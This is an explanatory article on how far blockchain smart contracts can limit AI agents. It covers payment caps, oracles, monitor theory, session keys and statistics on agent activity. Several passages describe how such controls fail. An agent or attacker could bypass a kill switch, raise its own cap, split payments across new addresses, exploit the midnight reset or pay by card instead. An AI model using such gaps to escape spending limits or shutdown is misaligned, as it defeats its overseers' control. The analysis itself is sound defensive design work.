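# What smart contracts can and cannot bind in the behaviour of AI systems

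## How a smart contract works and why people propose it for AI

A smart contract is a computer program that a blockchain network stores and runs. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many independent computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of it and add to it only by common agreement. The best-known network for smart contracts is Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH). Despite its name, a smart contract need not have anything to do with law. It holds balances and other records and changes them under fixed conditions. People use smart contracts mostly to move, trade and lend digital money, but over the past decade some researchers and companies have also proposed using them to enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI). They are mainly concerned with AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that their outputs cause actions such as payments, messages or commands.

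Smart contracts are usually compared to vending machines. Ethereum.org's *Introduction to smart contracts* credits the comparison to the computer scientist Nick Szabo. A buyer puts in money and makes a selection, and the machine dispenses a snack without a shop assistant. The page then gives a short program for a vending machine that starts with 100 cupcakes. Anybody can buy one for 1 ETH, but only the owner's account can refill the stock. Each condition is in a line that begins with "require". If the condition is false, the program stops and the purchase or refill fails.

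### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy data and wants to cap each payment at 50 dollars. It puts the budget into a smart account, which is an account that is itself a contract and checks each transaction against its rules before allowing it. The budget is held in tokens pegged to the dollar, and a separate token contract records who owns how many. The agent now starts a payment of 40 dollars to a supplier.

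At this point nothing has happened on-chain, meaning on the blockchain. The model has produced some text, which ordinary software turns into a transaction, a short message in a fixed format. According to ethereum.org's *Transactions*, the message contains the destination address, a serial number, a maximum fee and a data field with the instruction. The data field is encoded for machines to read. In a token transfer, the first four bytes identify the function, the next 32 hold the recipient's address and the last 32 hold the amount. If the token has six decimal places, 40 dollars become 40,000,000 units, or 2625a00 in the raw message's hexadecimal notation. Approving such a string without a translation is called "blind signing", and Ethereum's developers are introducing a standard that lets wallets display the meaning in plain words.

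Next, the agent's software signs the message using a private key that the smart account accepts. A private key is a secret number, 64 hexadecimal characters long on Ethereum, from which software derives a public key and an account address. Nobody can work backwards from the public key to the private one. The signature lets anyone verify that the holder of the key approved exactly this message, without exposing the key. According to ethereum.org's *Ethereum accounts*, owners of cryptocurrency hold keys, while the funds stay on the ledger. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) therefore classes a key as a bearer asset, closer to cash than to a revocable permission. A valid signature is the same whether an employee, an agent or a thief produced it.

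The software broadcasts the signed transaction, which joins a pool of pending transactions. A validator, meaning a node that has put up ether as security and helps to add new blocks of transactions, selects and runs it. The smart account's code checks that the request comes from an accepted key and that 40 tokens is within the limit of 50. It then calls the token contract, which checks that the account holds at least 40 tokens and makes the payment by subtracting 40 from the account's balance and adding 40 to the supplier's.

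If the agent had tried to send 60 dollars, the comparison would have failed and the transaction would have reverted. According to documentation from Alchemy, a company that supplies tools to blockchain developers, a revert undoes every change back up the whole chain of contract calls, so a transaction either completes or leaves the records as they were. The sender may still owe a fee, because the network charges for computation in units called gas and the validator has done some work. In an example from *Transactions*, a plain transfer of ether takes 21,000 units of gas, which costs 0.0042 ETH at a price of 200 billionths of an ether per unit.

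A smart contract compares numbers exactly as its code specifies, whatever its author wrote or meant elsewhere. In a teaching example from Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Reacting to Unwanted Behavior*, the code requires a number to be smaller than 100. The accompanying text explains that the transaction fails for a number bigger than 100, but omits that it also fails for 100 itself.

After a while the network marks the block as final. *Transactions* estimates that altering it would then take an attack costing many billions of dollars. The agent therefore cannot take back a payment and pretend it never happened, but the company also cannot recover 40 dollars that the agent sent to the wrong supplier.

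### Why a contract is hard to cheat

Altering the contract on one server does not lift the 50-dollar cap. The operator, or the agent itself after gaining control of the company's server, could run a copy in which the limit is 500 dollars. But every other node runs the original code on the same transaction, gets a revert, and rejects any block that contains a different result.

This works only because the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting records and the same input always give the same output. Ethereum.org's *Oracles* gives the example of two nodes that run the same contract. If one got 3 and the other got 7, the network could no longer agree on its own records. Nodes therefore handle only yes-or-no questions that they can settle from data on the chain, such as whether the holder of a key signed, whether an account has enough funds, and whether a transaction is valid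 under the contract. Anyone who wants the network to accept a false answer has to win over a large part of it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, regard this as the main security benefit of decentralisation, because compromising many separate parties is usually harder than compromising one.

Repeating the computation across thousands of nodes protects the execution of a rule but does not improve the rule itself. If a programmer typed 500 where the company meant 50, the nodes will all apply 500. *Ethereum accounts* states that nobody can change a contract's code after deployment, so the programmer cannot simply correct the mistake, though a designer can provide in advance for a replacement.

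A language model, by contrast, produces varying outputs for identical inputs, as Algithami notes, because the software draws each piece of text partly at random. If every node queried the model, their answers would soon differ. Engineers can remove the randomness with some effort, but running a large model on every node would still be expensive. In practice, the AI runs off-chain, on ordinary computers, and the contract handles only the requests the AI sends it.

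### What a contract cannot do by itself

The design that makes a contract hard to cheat also limits what it can read to the chain's own records and the data included in a transaction. It cannot open a web page to look up an exchange rate, for example, because nodes that did so at slightly different moments would get different figures. The company's smart account can compare an amount with a limit, or an address with a list of approved suppliers, but it cannot check whether the supplier delivered the data or whether the data were worth 40 dollars.

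An oracle fills this gap by reporting outside facts to a contract. A program off-chain fetches the fact and sends it in as a transaction, after which all nodes read the same stored value. Crop insurance is a typical use, with a payout that depends on reported weather. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can establish that a figure came from a particular weather site, but not that the site was right about the rain. The discussion of deposits and penalties covers how oracles fail and what it costs to keep their reports honest. O'Reilly's *Chapter 11. Oracles* notes that contracts also have no source of randomness of their own. A contract that selects an agent's transactions for surprise inspection must therefore get its random numbers from elsewhere.

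Smart contracts also cannot keep data secret. *Security Considerations*, part of the documentation for Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, warns that everything in a contract is publicly visible, including variables that the programmer has marked "private". The company could not store a password there, or the questions of an unannounced safety test, but it can store a commitment to such data. A hash function turns any data, from one word to all the numbers that make up an AI model, into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single digit of the data gives a different hash, and there is no practical way to compute the data from the hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the publisher to the data without revealing them. Consensys' *Public on-chain Data* recommends that bidders in sealed-bid auctions first publish the hash of a bid and reveal the bid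 later. Bidders should mix in a random number before hashing, since anyone could otherwise hash every plausible bid and look for a match. An AI developer can commit to a model in the same way, so that anyone who later receives the model's files can detect a swap. However, the hash carries no information about how the model behaves, and Allen and colleagues state plainly that knowing which model ran does not establish that the model deserves trust.

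Cost is another obstacle, because every validator re-executes every transaction and users pay for the duplication through gas. *Introduction to smart contracts* puts the maximum size of a contract at 24 kilobytes, whereas the files of a large language model run to many gigabytes. Heavy computation therefore has to happen off-chain, and the contract needs evidence that it was done correctly. One source of evidence is trusted hardware, an area of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs a statement of which code it ran. Allen and colleagues report that using it slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent. However, users have to trust anyone with physical access to the machine, because manufacturers designed these chips to withstand hostile software, not physical tampering. They also have to trust the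 manufacturer, since an outsider cannot rule out that it has left a way in.

A smart contract has no private key and runs only when a transaction calls it. It cannot monitor an agent or freeze an account at midnight on its own. Some rules still work well under this limitation. If an agent's permission expires on Friday, the contract can check the date when the next request arrives and reject it. But if the unspent budget is to go back to the company on Friday, someone must send a transaction on or after that day, or the money stays where it is.

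### Where the idea of using contracts on AI comes from

In 2016 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published an essay entitled *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. Cryptoeconomics is the design of systems that use cryptography and money to keep self-interested strangers within rules. X-risk, or existential risk, includes the danger that advanced AI might destroy humanity. As quoted in *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, Buterin argues that both communities are working on fundamentally the same problem, how to regulate "a very complex and very smart system with unpredictable emergent properties" with a simple, dumb system that stays rigid once created.

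On the blockchain side, the smart system is the crowd of traders, validators and thieves seeking profit, and the dumb one is the protocol. On the AI side, the smart system is the AI. The two problems are similar, but a solution for blockchains won't automatically work for AI. A coin exists only on the ledger, so whoever writes the ledger's rules controls all access to it, whereas an AI model runs on a computer that works without any blockchain.

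Allen and colleagues make a more recent argument for combining the two. Human dealings depend heavily on unwritten rules. Nobody has to tell a lawyer that invented citations will ruin a case, and courts settle what a contract leaves vague. AI agents do not reliably follow such rules, and they respond less than people do to the threat of a lawsuit or a lost reputation. Blockchain protocols developed among anonymous strangers whom courts could not easily reach, so their designers learned to write rules that work when everyone takes them literally. This is a good argument for explicit limits on agents, but a weaker one for blockchains in particular, because a bank can also set an explicit limit on a payment card.

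A blockchain might add protection against whoever administers the limit, which is the main theme of the "blockchain-tethered AI" proposals. In *Blockchain Tethered AI* (O'Reilly, 2023), Karen Kilroy, Lynn Riley and Deepak Bhatta found no standard way to check an AI system for tampering, identify who had authorised a change, or switch a system off when its shareholders preferred to let it run. They propose a "tether", which they liken to a log. The blockchain records designated parts of a model's history, such as its training data, experiments and stakeholder approvals, so that engineers can trace a fault and restore the model to an earlier state. They also want restrictions, above all an "immutable kill switch that AI can never covertly code around".

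The three authors worked together at a company that sells blockchain products, and they claim more for the tether than its mechanism can do. A log that nobody can rewrite is valuable because it makes tampering evident afterwards, but it does not stop a machine. A contract can hold a record that reads "off", but software or hardware next to the AI must then look up that record and cut the power. Anyone who controls that software or hardware can disable it without changing the blockchain. The book also recommends a back door known only to humans, but a public contract could not keep it secret, because any AI able to read the chain could read it too.

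The case for these proposals is still stronger than the kill switch suggests. Most limits on AI today sit either in the model's training or in software that the operator runs. Clever wording can sometimes get a model to act against its training, and an operator under commercial pressure can edit a configuration file without anyone outside noticing. Neither method works on a contract with no provision for change. Its rule is public and runs on machines that belong to neither the AI nor the operator. The contract checks only whether a request meets the rule, so a request for 60 dollars under a 50-dollar cap is reverted whether it comes from a highly intelligent agent or a faulty script. Allen and colleagues expect defences inside the model to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy, and they recommend assurances at the level of the surrounding system. At its best, a smart contract would supply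 one such assurance, because neither the AI nor its operator could quietly alter the rule.

The same survey also describes a problem with this hope. When a blockchain community votes to change its own contracts, the vote can take effect directly as a change in code. For an AI model that runs off-chain, Allen and colleagues write, "this link is broken". A rule about the model may be unalterable and still have no control over it.

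### Preventing and penalising

Allen and colleagues distinguish two ways that blockchain protocols secure themselves. Cryptography makes some unwanted actions impossible, and economic incentives make others too expensive to be worthwhile. Ethereum relies on both. Nobody can spend from an ordinary account without a valid signature, however much they are willing to pay. A validator can behave dishonestly, but it risks losing the ether it has put up as security.

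A contract can therefore "bind" an AI system either by preventing an action or by penalising it. The 50-dollar cap prevents a payment of 60 dollars from the smart account, whatever the agent wants or would gain. Now suppose the company also promises that its agent will not pass customers' data to outsiders, and locks 1,000 dollars in a contract, to be forfeited if the agent does so. This contract penalises a leak but cannot prevent it, because the agent's message never passes through the contract. To protect customers, the penalty has to be enforceable, which requires somebody to notice the leak and prove it in a form that the contract accepts. The sum must also be large enough to outweigh what the company gains from the leak, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If one leak in ten is discovered, the company's expected loss from a 1,000-dollar deposit is at most 100 dollars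 per leak.

A penalty also deters only if someone minds losing the money. Allen and colleagues suggest economic deterrents for settings in which the agents "are designed to be rational", but an agent that has misread its instructions, or is following instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, may not take the deposit into account. In that case the penalty can work only by giving the company a reason to build and supervise the agent more carefully. Prevention works regardless of anyone's motives, but only for actions that cannot happen without the contract.

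## Which rules a contract can enforce, and which AI actions it can reach

The 50-dollar cap works because every payment from the smart account must pass a check that can refuse it. Computer scientists studied such checks long before anyone proposed them for AI agents. They usually call them monitors, meaning programs that run beside another program and step in when it is about to break a rule. Their results apply to smart contracts with little change, and cover both the form a rule must have to be enforceable and the control the monitor must have over the actions.

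### Rules that a step-by-step check can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it if its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and the proposed next step, but no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". A system breaks a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every forbidden run σ has a finite beginning σ[..i] such that σ[..i] followed by every continuation τ is still forbidden.

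One simple rule is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, which changes when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops any attempt to send. A smart contract can likewise store the bit, or a running total, check each new request against it, and revert requests that break the rule. A revert refuses one request and leaves the agent running, whereas the monitors in the theory halt the whole program. This makes little difference, because Schneider found that allowing monitors to notify the program instead of halting it does not let them enforce more rules.

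A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller may do nothing and the delay never becomes a breach that later service could not repair. For the same reason, no contract can enforce the rule that a supplier eventually delivers the data an agent has paid for.

Other rules are unenforceable because they compare what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. Schneider's example is the flow of secret information. A public value reveals a secret one if the public value would have differed had the secret been different. Some standards people want AI systems to meet have the same form. Whether an agent rejected a loan applicant because of her sex depends on what it would have done with the same application from a man, which the record of a single decision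 does not show.

A designer can often replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that a monitor can check. For example, forbidding all messages after a program reads a file prevents it from leaking the file by message, but also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, the monitor refuses everything. A designer can combine enforceable rules without blocking more than the rules require by running their monitors together, such as one that enforces a cap and another that enforces an approved list of recipients.

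Enforcement also requires that the system cannot tamper with the monitor and that every relevant step reaches it. A blockchain protects well against tampering but does nothing to ensure the second condition. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule's definition of sending must include them all. The cap on the smart account covers only one way of paying, so an agent that can also use a company credit card saved in a browser can spend more than 50 dollars at once, even if the contract works perfectly.

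### Controllable, observable-only and unseen actions

Some safety properties are unenforceable because no monitor can prevent the event that breaks them. Suppose a rule says that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The breach happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program.

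*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this difference into the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable-only ones, which it can register but not prevent. The paper examines two rules. One forbids any login for at least 3 time units after a failure, and the other requires a delivery within 3 time units of a request. The paper represents time as a series of clock ticks. Ticks and failures are observable-only, while logins are controllable.

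The monitor enforces the login rule by recording the failure, counting ticks, and refusing every login until the fourth tick. The third tick would be too early, because the first may come immediately after the failure, leaving little more than two full time units between the failure and the third tick. Only a login can break the rule, and the monitor can refuse logins, so it never has to stop a tick or a failure.

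For the delivery rule, suppose a request arrives and three ticks pass without a delivery. The rule is not yet broken, because the delivery may still come before the fourth tick. A monitor that halted the system now would stop runs that were about to comply. If the monitor waits and the next event is the fourth tick, the rule is broken, and the monitor could not have blocked the tick.

Both rules are safety properties in the older sense. Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition, requiring every forbidden run to contain a step that is not observable-only and after which no continuation can comply with the rule. The login rule meets this definition, but the delivery rule does not. A contract can therefore enforce a waiting period, such as a rule that the account pays no supplier until 24 hours after the company has approved that supplier, but it cannot enforce delivery within three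 days of payment.

The theory assumes that the monitor receives every action, including those it cannot prevent. This is reasonable for a program on a single computer, but an AI agent does most of its work off-chain, and a contract is not notified when the agent edits a document. Applying the theory to contracts therefore requires adding a third class to the scheme of Basin and colleagues, for unseen actions, those the contract has no record of. An off-chain action is unseen unless somebody reports it on-chain, which makes it observable-only.

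Better programming cannot make up for information missing from the chain. Suppose an agent pays 40 dollars for data in each of two runs, then files the data in one and emails it to a competitor in the other. The contract works only from the chain's records, which are identical for both runs, so it must treat both payments alike. It can prevent the leak only by refusing both, which also blocks the honest purchase.

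### A theorem about gates for AI agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this line of theory to AI agents that use tools. The paper considers a gate that sits before actions nobody can undo. For each proposed action, the gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. A gate enforces a rule effectively if it lets no breach through and never blocks or alters anything in a run that complies. The main theorem is:

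A gate can effectively enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

Here P is a rule that at least one run satisfies, and Good(P) is the set of finite histories that do not yet contain a breach. RA is the set of rules that a register automaton can check. A register automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, a few memory slots and a counter for each key, such as each recipient. T is the set of comparisons the machine may make, and Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no answers it may obtain from outside. In words, a gate can enforce a rule if every breach becomes evident at a definite moment and a machine with this memory and these answers can recognise that moment.

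One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine and blocks any action that would take the machine into a forbidden state. The other half starts from a rule that is not a safety property. Such a rule forbids at least one run whose every finite beginning could still continue into a permitted run. A gate that never blocks permitted runs must allow every step of that forbidden run, and so lets all of it through.

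Ray calls the source of the outside answers an oracle and assumes its answers are correct, but a blockchain oracle can be wrong. When a contract relies on a blockchain oracle, the theorem guarantees only that the contract applies the rule to the reports it receives.

The paper's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. It must never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

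A contract can enforce the daily cap. It records how much each recipient has received that day and allows a transfer only if it would not take the total above the cap. If the cap is 50 dollars and a supplier has already received 30, the contract allows a further 20 but blocks a further 25. This works only if the assistant has no other way to move the money and the contract has a reliable source for the date. The contract applies the cap to each address rather than each person, so a supplier with ten addresses could receive 500 dollars a day.

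The contract can enforce a user's revocation for transfers but not for emails. Once the revocation is on the chain, the contract can refuse every later transfer, although a payment that a validator processes just before the revocation still goes through. Emails do not pass through the contract. A mail server could check the contract's record before sending anything, but whoever runs the server could remove that check, as with the kill switch.

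The rule about personal data is harder still to enforce. Whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning, and Ray leaves questions of meaning to a fallible judge. Submitting the text to a public contract for checking would also publish any personal data in it. The company could settle for a stricter rule that lets the mail server send only to approved recipients, whatever the message contains. This rule needs no judge, but the server would refuse even harmless messages to anyone else.

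A rule can be enforceable and still be hard to analyse. Ray shows that no program can decide in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rules use two counters that can go up and down, and can test whether those counters are at zero. A program can decide this if, among other restrictions, the counters only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Daily caps and revocation fit within these restrictions. An author who may be unable to correct a contract after deployment has good reason to stay within them.

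An agent keeps running after an action is blocked, and the refusal may affect what it does next. Ray compared 389 pairs of runs in which attackers had planted instructions for an agent, with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Ray treats the five as proof that the gate changed the agent's later behaviour, but chance could account for some of them unless the runs were otherwise free of randomness. Either way, an agent whose 60-dollar payment reverts can turn to an action outside the contract's reach, such as emailing an employee to ask for the money.

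### Holding an action back

The monitors and gates described so far decide on each action immediately. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can wait. Their "edit automaton" can suppress an action and insert it later. It signals to the program that each action has succeeded, but carries out none of them until the sequence as a whole complies with the rule. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

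Delaying an action makes it possible to enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate must allow or block each payment when it comes. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have followed. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then carry out both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any computable rule that permits doing nothing and under which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. A run of payments and confirmations, for instance, becomes valid again after each confirmation.

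Escrow gives a smart contract this power over money. The agent's 40 dollars go into the contract's balance instead of the supplier's. If the confirmation arrives, the contract sends the money to the supplier. If the deadline passes without a confirmation, the company can claim the money back.

Ligatti and colleagues list limitations of their monitors that determine whether the same method works for other actions. A monitor cannot hold back an action that depends on an outside system, or postpone one that would have a different effect later. It also cannot carry out an action on the program's behalf if it lacks a secret key that the action requires.

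None of these obstacles applies to tokens in escrow. The whole payment takes place on the ledger, tokens pegged to the dollar hold much the same value over a few days, and the contract needs no private key to pay out of its own balance. But a contract cannot send an email, and the email cannot bring a reply until somebody sends it. A web search is useless without its results, and a command to a machine may be dangerous if it arrives a minute late. Escrow therefore works only for money and other entries on the ledger, such as tokens that represent something else.

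Escrow enforces the rule that the supplier receives no payment before delivery is confirmed, which is a safety property, but even this control over money cannot make the supplier deliver. Escrow also holds only the payment. Once the supplier has sent the data, no contract can retrieve them, so a buyer who controls the confirmation could keep the data and let the deadline pass. The protection therefore depends on how reliable the confirming person, oracle or judge is.

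### Ten actions sorted by class

A contract may be able to control only part of a single act by an agent. Under x402, a protocol for payments by software, a service responds to a request with its price. The agent's software signs an authorisation to pay, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents registered on blockchains, the protocol itself runs off-chain, and its payments look the same on-chain as any other authorised transfer of the same token. A contract that holds the money could block the payment, but it would have no record of what the agent asked for or received.

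The table assumes that the agent works for a company with a smart account and that no other software consults the contract unless the entry mentions it.

| Action | Class | Reach of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from the smart account | Controllable | Can refuse the payment, but not one by card or from another account |
| Transfer a token | Controllable | The token's contract keeps the balances, so no transfer happens without it |
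| Vote on-chain | Controllable | Can reject an ineligible vote; has no record of the reasons for a valid one |
| Fetch a decryption key | Controllable if the key's holders follow the contract | Can refuse permission; use of the key after its release is unseen |
| Call a paid service | Payment controllable, call unseen | Can refuse the money; has no record of the request or the answer |
| Send an email | Unseen, or observable-only if the mail server reports it | Can record the report, but not recall the message |
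| Write code | Unseen | Receives nothing unless the code later sends it a transaction |
| Give advice | Unseen | Can refuse a payment that follows from the advice, but not the advice |
| Copy a file | Unseen | A published hash can identify a copy, but not reveal that one exists |
| Move a robot arm | Observable-only if a sensor reports it, otherwise unseen | The report arrives after the movement |

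Every action a contract can control requires something the agent can get only with the contract's approval, such as money, a valid vote or a key. Other software can extend this control to emails or a robot's movements, if the mail server or the robot's controller carries out the agent's requests only with the contract's approval. The limit then holds only as long as the agent has no other way to send mail or move the robot.

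### How much of what agents do involves payment

Published data suggest that payments make up a small share of what agents do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file) by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, and the example given is an email to a customer, which a spending contract could not have stopped. The sample covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in it were real or simulated.

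*AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. File operations made up 39.9 per cent of the calls and commands typed into the operating system 37.4 per cent. Most of the rest set up or tracked work, operated on GitHub itself, or reviewed code. *AgentLogs* has no category for payments, although a typed command can in principle do almost anything, including make a payment. In *TraceLab* (2026), commands were the most common type of call, followed by file operations.

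These counts exaggerate the share of coding, because one programming task may take dozens of calls while a purchase may take only a few. They also do not measure harm, since one bad payment can do more damage than a thousand file edits. But they show that most of the recorded activity is reading files, editing them and running commands, which a smart contract neither controls nor observes.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 tools in 19,388 public software packages. Packages for software and IT work received 90 per cent of downloads, and those for business, finance and customer service received 5 per cent. Stein cautions that downloads are only a rough guide to use. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8 per cent of those catalogued. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web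 browser, grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads over roughly the same period. This growth makes it harder to route an agent's payments through one contract, because an agent with a browser and a saved card can buy from the same sites as a person.

Payments on blockchains are numerous but tiny, and many are not purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on the Base blockchain over 280 days, which totalled 44.1 million dollars, an average of about 32 cents. By tracing where the money came from and went, the researchers classed 21 per cent of the payments as fictitious, meaning that the money returned to the same wallet or circled within a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of linked accounts. Only 187,861 dollars demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, but they could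 not identify most of the remaining recipients, so independent trade may be much higher, up to 20.3 million dollars. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted a further 11.64 million such payments on Base in 30 days, worth 639,049 dollars in total, an average of 5 to 6 cents.

Agents also spend money through ordinary payment companies such as Stripe, and Allen and colleagues conclude that blockchain developers have not yet shown with figures that their systems serve agents better. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that Stripe's wallet, Link, served about 200 agents. According to Inc. Russia (2026), agents' daily spending through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, although Stripe did not disclose the amounts. The same article reports that agents placed about 500 of the roughly 320 million Uber trips and orders in the last week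 of October. A cap on the company's smart account does not apply when an agent buys a flight through Link, because the purchase goes through Stripe's systems.

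## Payments and token transfers

A contract has more control over payments from a smart account than over anything else an AI agent does. The protection this gives depends on how the company words the limit. Some natural ways of capping an agent at 100 dollars a day let it lose 200 dollars within minutes, or empty the account.

### From the agent's signature to the payment

An ordinary Ethereum account requires only a signature from the right key. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* standard allows accounts to have additional rules without changing the network itself. According to OpenZeppelin's *Account Abstraction*, developers have widely adopted the standard.

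Suppose again that the agent wants to pay a supplier 40 dollars. Its software fills in a request, called a "UserOperation" in the standard. The request contains the smart account's address, a serial number, fee limits, and an instruction to transfer 40 tokens to the supplier. The software signs all of this with the agent's key. The signature also covers the identity of the blockchain, so nobody can reuse the request on another chain, and the serial number prevents anyone from submitting it twice.

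The request goes to a bundler, an operator that collects requests from many accounts and submits them together as one ordinary transaction. The bundler first simulates each account's checks on its own computer and discards any request that fails them, so many refused requests never reach the chain.

The bundler's transaction calls the EntryPoint, a contract that many smart accounts share. The EntryPoint validates every request in the batch before it executes any of them. To validate a request, it calls the account's validation function, which checks the signature and pays the expected fee. If the function rejects the request, the EntryPoint must skip it and may cancel the entire batch. The EntryPoint then passes the remaining instructions to their accounts, and the company's account calls the token contract to move the 40 dollars. The account must refuse payment instructions that don't come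 from the EntryPoint, because otherwise anyone could avoid validation by calling its payment function directly.

The standard requires a signature check, but leaves rules about amount, recipient, function and time to the account's developer. The request contains the amount, recipient and function, but a developer can easily check the wrong part of it. In a token payment, the call's destination is the token contract, and the supplier's address is inside the call's data. If the developer checks only the destination against a list of approved addresses, the account will refuse all token payments until somebody adds the token contract to the list, and will then allow token payments to anyone.

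The account must also restrict which functions the agent can call. Besides "transfer", a token contract has a function called "approve", which lets another address withdraw tokens later. If a developer caps transfers but not approvals, a single call to "approve" can let another address withdraw the whole balance. The agent's key must not be able to call the functions that change the account's settings, or the agent could raise its own cap. One request can contain several calls, so the account has to check each call and compare the total payment with the limit.

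Time is harder to check during validation. The bundler runs its simulation shortly before the real transaction, so a check that reads the clock could pass in the simulation and fail on the chain. *EIP-4337*, an early draft of the standard (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), therefore barred validation code from reading the clock. The current standard instead lets the validation function return a start and end time for the request. This is enough for a key that expires on Friday, but code that enforces a daily cap must read the date to reset the running total. It can do this most simply in the execution step, since the restrictions in Ethereum's *ERC-7562* apply only to validation.

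Checking the cap during execution also prevents two requests in the same batch from both passing against an outdated total. The EntryPoint validates the entire batch before executing any of it, so this could happen if the account checked payments against the running total during validation but updated the total only during execution. The standard normally allows only one request per account in a batch, but it exempts accounts that have locked up a stake. However, the account still pays the fee for a request that fails during execution.

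### Allowances and session keys

The company could also limit the agent with a token allowance, which doesn't require a smart account. The company calls the token contract's "approve" function to let the agent's address withdraw up to 100 dollars. The token contract stores this number and subtracts each withdrawal from it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, distinguishes this limit, which the token contract enforces, from limits that a smart account enforces.

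An allowance of 100 dollars does not refill, so the agent can spend only 100 dollars in total until the company renews it. This is stricter than a daily cap of the same size. But a basic allowance covers only one token, has no expiry date, and lets the agent send the money to anybody. Renewing it is also a nuisance if the agent makes purchases every day. If the company grants an unlimited allowance to avoid renewals, the allowance no longer limits how much the agent can spend.

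A session key offers finer control because it is an additional private key that the smart account accepts only for certain requests. *Session Keys*, by the smart-account software supplier ZeroDev, gives the examples of a key that works with only one application, a key that can spend at most 1,000 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar), and a key that expires in three days. A developer can combine all three limits in one key. The company using the agent keeps the owner's key to itself and gives the agent only the session key. A thief who steals the session key can do no more than the agent could, and the company can cancel the key with a single transaction.

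Smart accounts can also apply rules that depend on past activity, such as a daily limit on the agent's spending. An allowance cannot enforce a daily limit because it is a single number that does not reset automatically.

### A daily cap of 100 dollars

In simplified form, the payment function of a smart account with a daily cap looks like this:

```
pay(recipient, amount):
    require caller == ENTRY_POINT
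    today = floor(block_time / 86400)
    if today > last_day:
        last_day = today
        spent = 0
    require spent + amount <= 100
    spent = spent + amount
    require token.transfer(recipient, amount)
```

The block time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Dividing it by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, and rounding down gives the current day's number. On the first payment of a new day, the function resets the total to zero. If the agent then pays 60 dollars and later 40, the total reaches 100, and a request for one more dollar reverts. If the token transfer itself fails, the addition to the total reverts too, so a failed payment does not count against the budget.

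The developer might keep a separate total for each recipient, so that no supplier receives more than 100 dollars a day. With *n* recipients, the agent can then spend 100 × *n* dollars a day. In practice this doesn't limit total spending, because anyone can create new addresses for free. One design goal of ERC-4337 is to let people generate an address on their own computer and start receiving money immediately. An attacker who controls the agent could make it pay 100 dollars to each of 500 new addresses, taking 50,000 dollars in a day without exceeding the cap for any recipient.

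The function above has one overall total, so new addresses do not help the attacker. But the total resets at midnight, so the agent can pay 100 dollars at 23:58 and another 100 at 00:02 without breaking the rule. The reset follows Coordinated Universal Time, so it happens in the early evening in New York and may fall within working hours.

A rolling window closes this gap. Instead of resetting the total, the account adds up all payments from the previous 24 hours. It allows a payment *a* at time *t* only if

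*a* + (sum of all payments made after *t* − 24 hours) ≤ 100.

Storing the time and amount of every payment costs gas. A cheaper version stores one total per hour and adds the current hour's total to those of the previous 24 hours. This may count a payment for up to an hour too long but never drops one too early. Another cheap method refills the budget steadily, at about 4.17 dollars an hour up to a maximum of 100. This prevents the jump at midnight, but an agent that starts with a full budget can still spend 200 dollars over 24 hours, 100 immediately and 100 as the budget refills.

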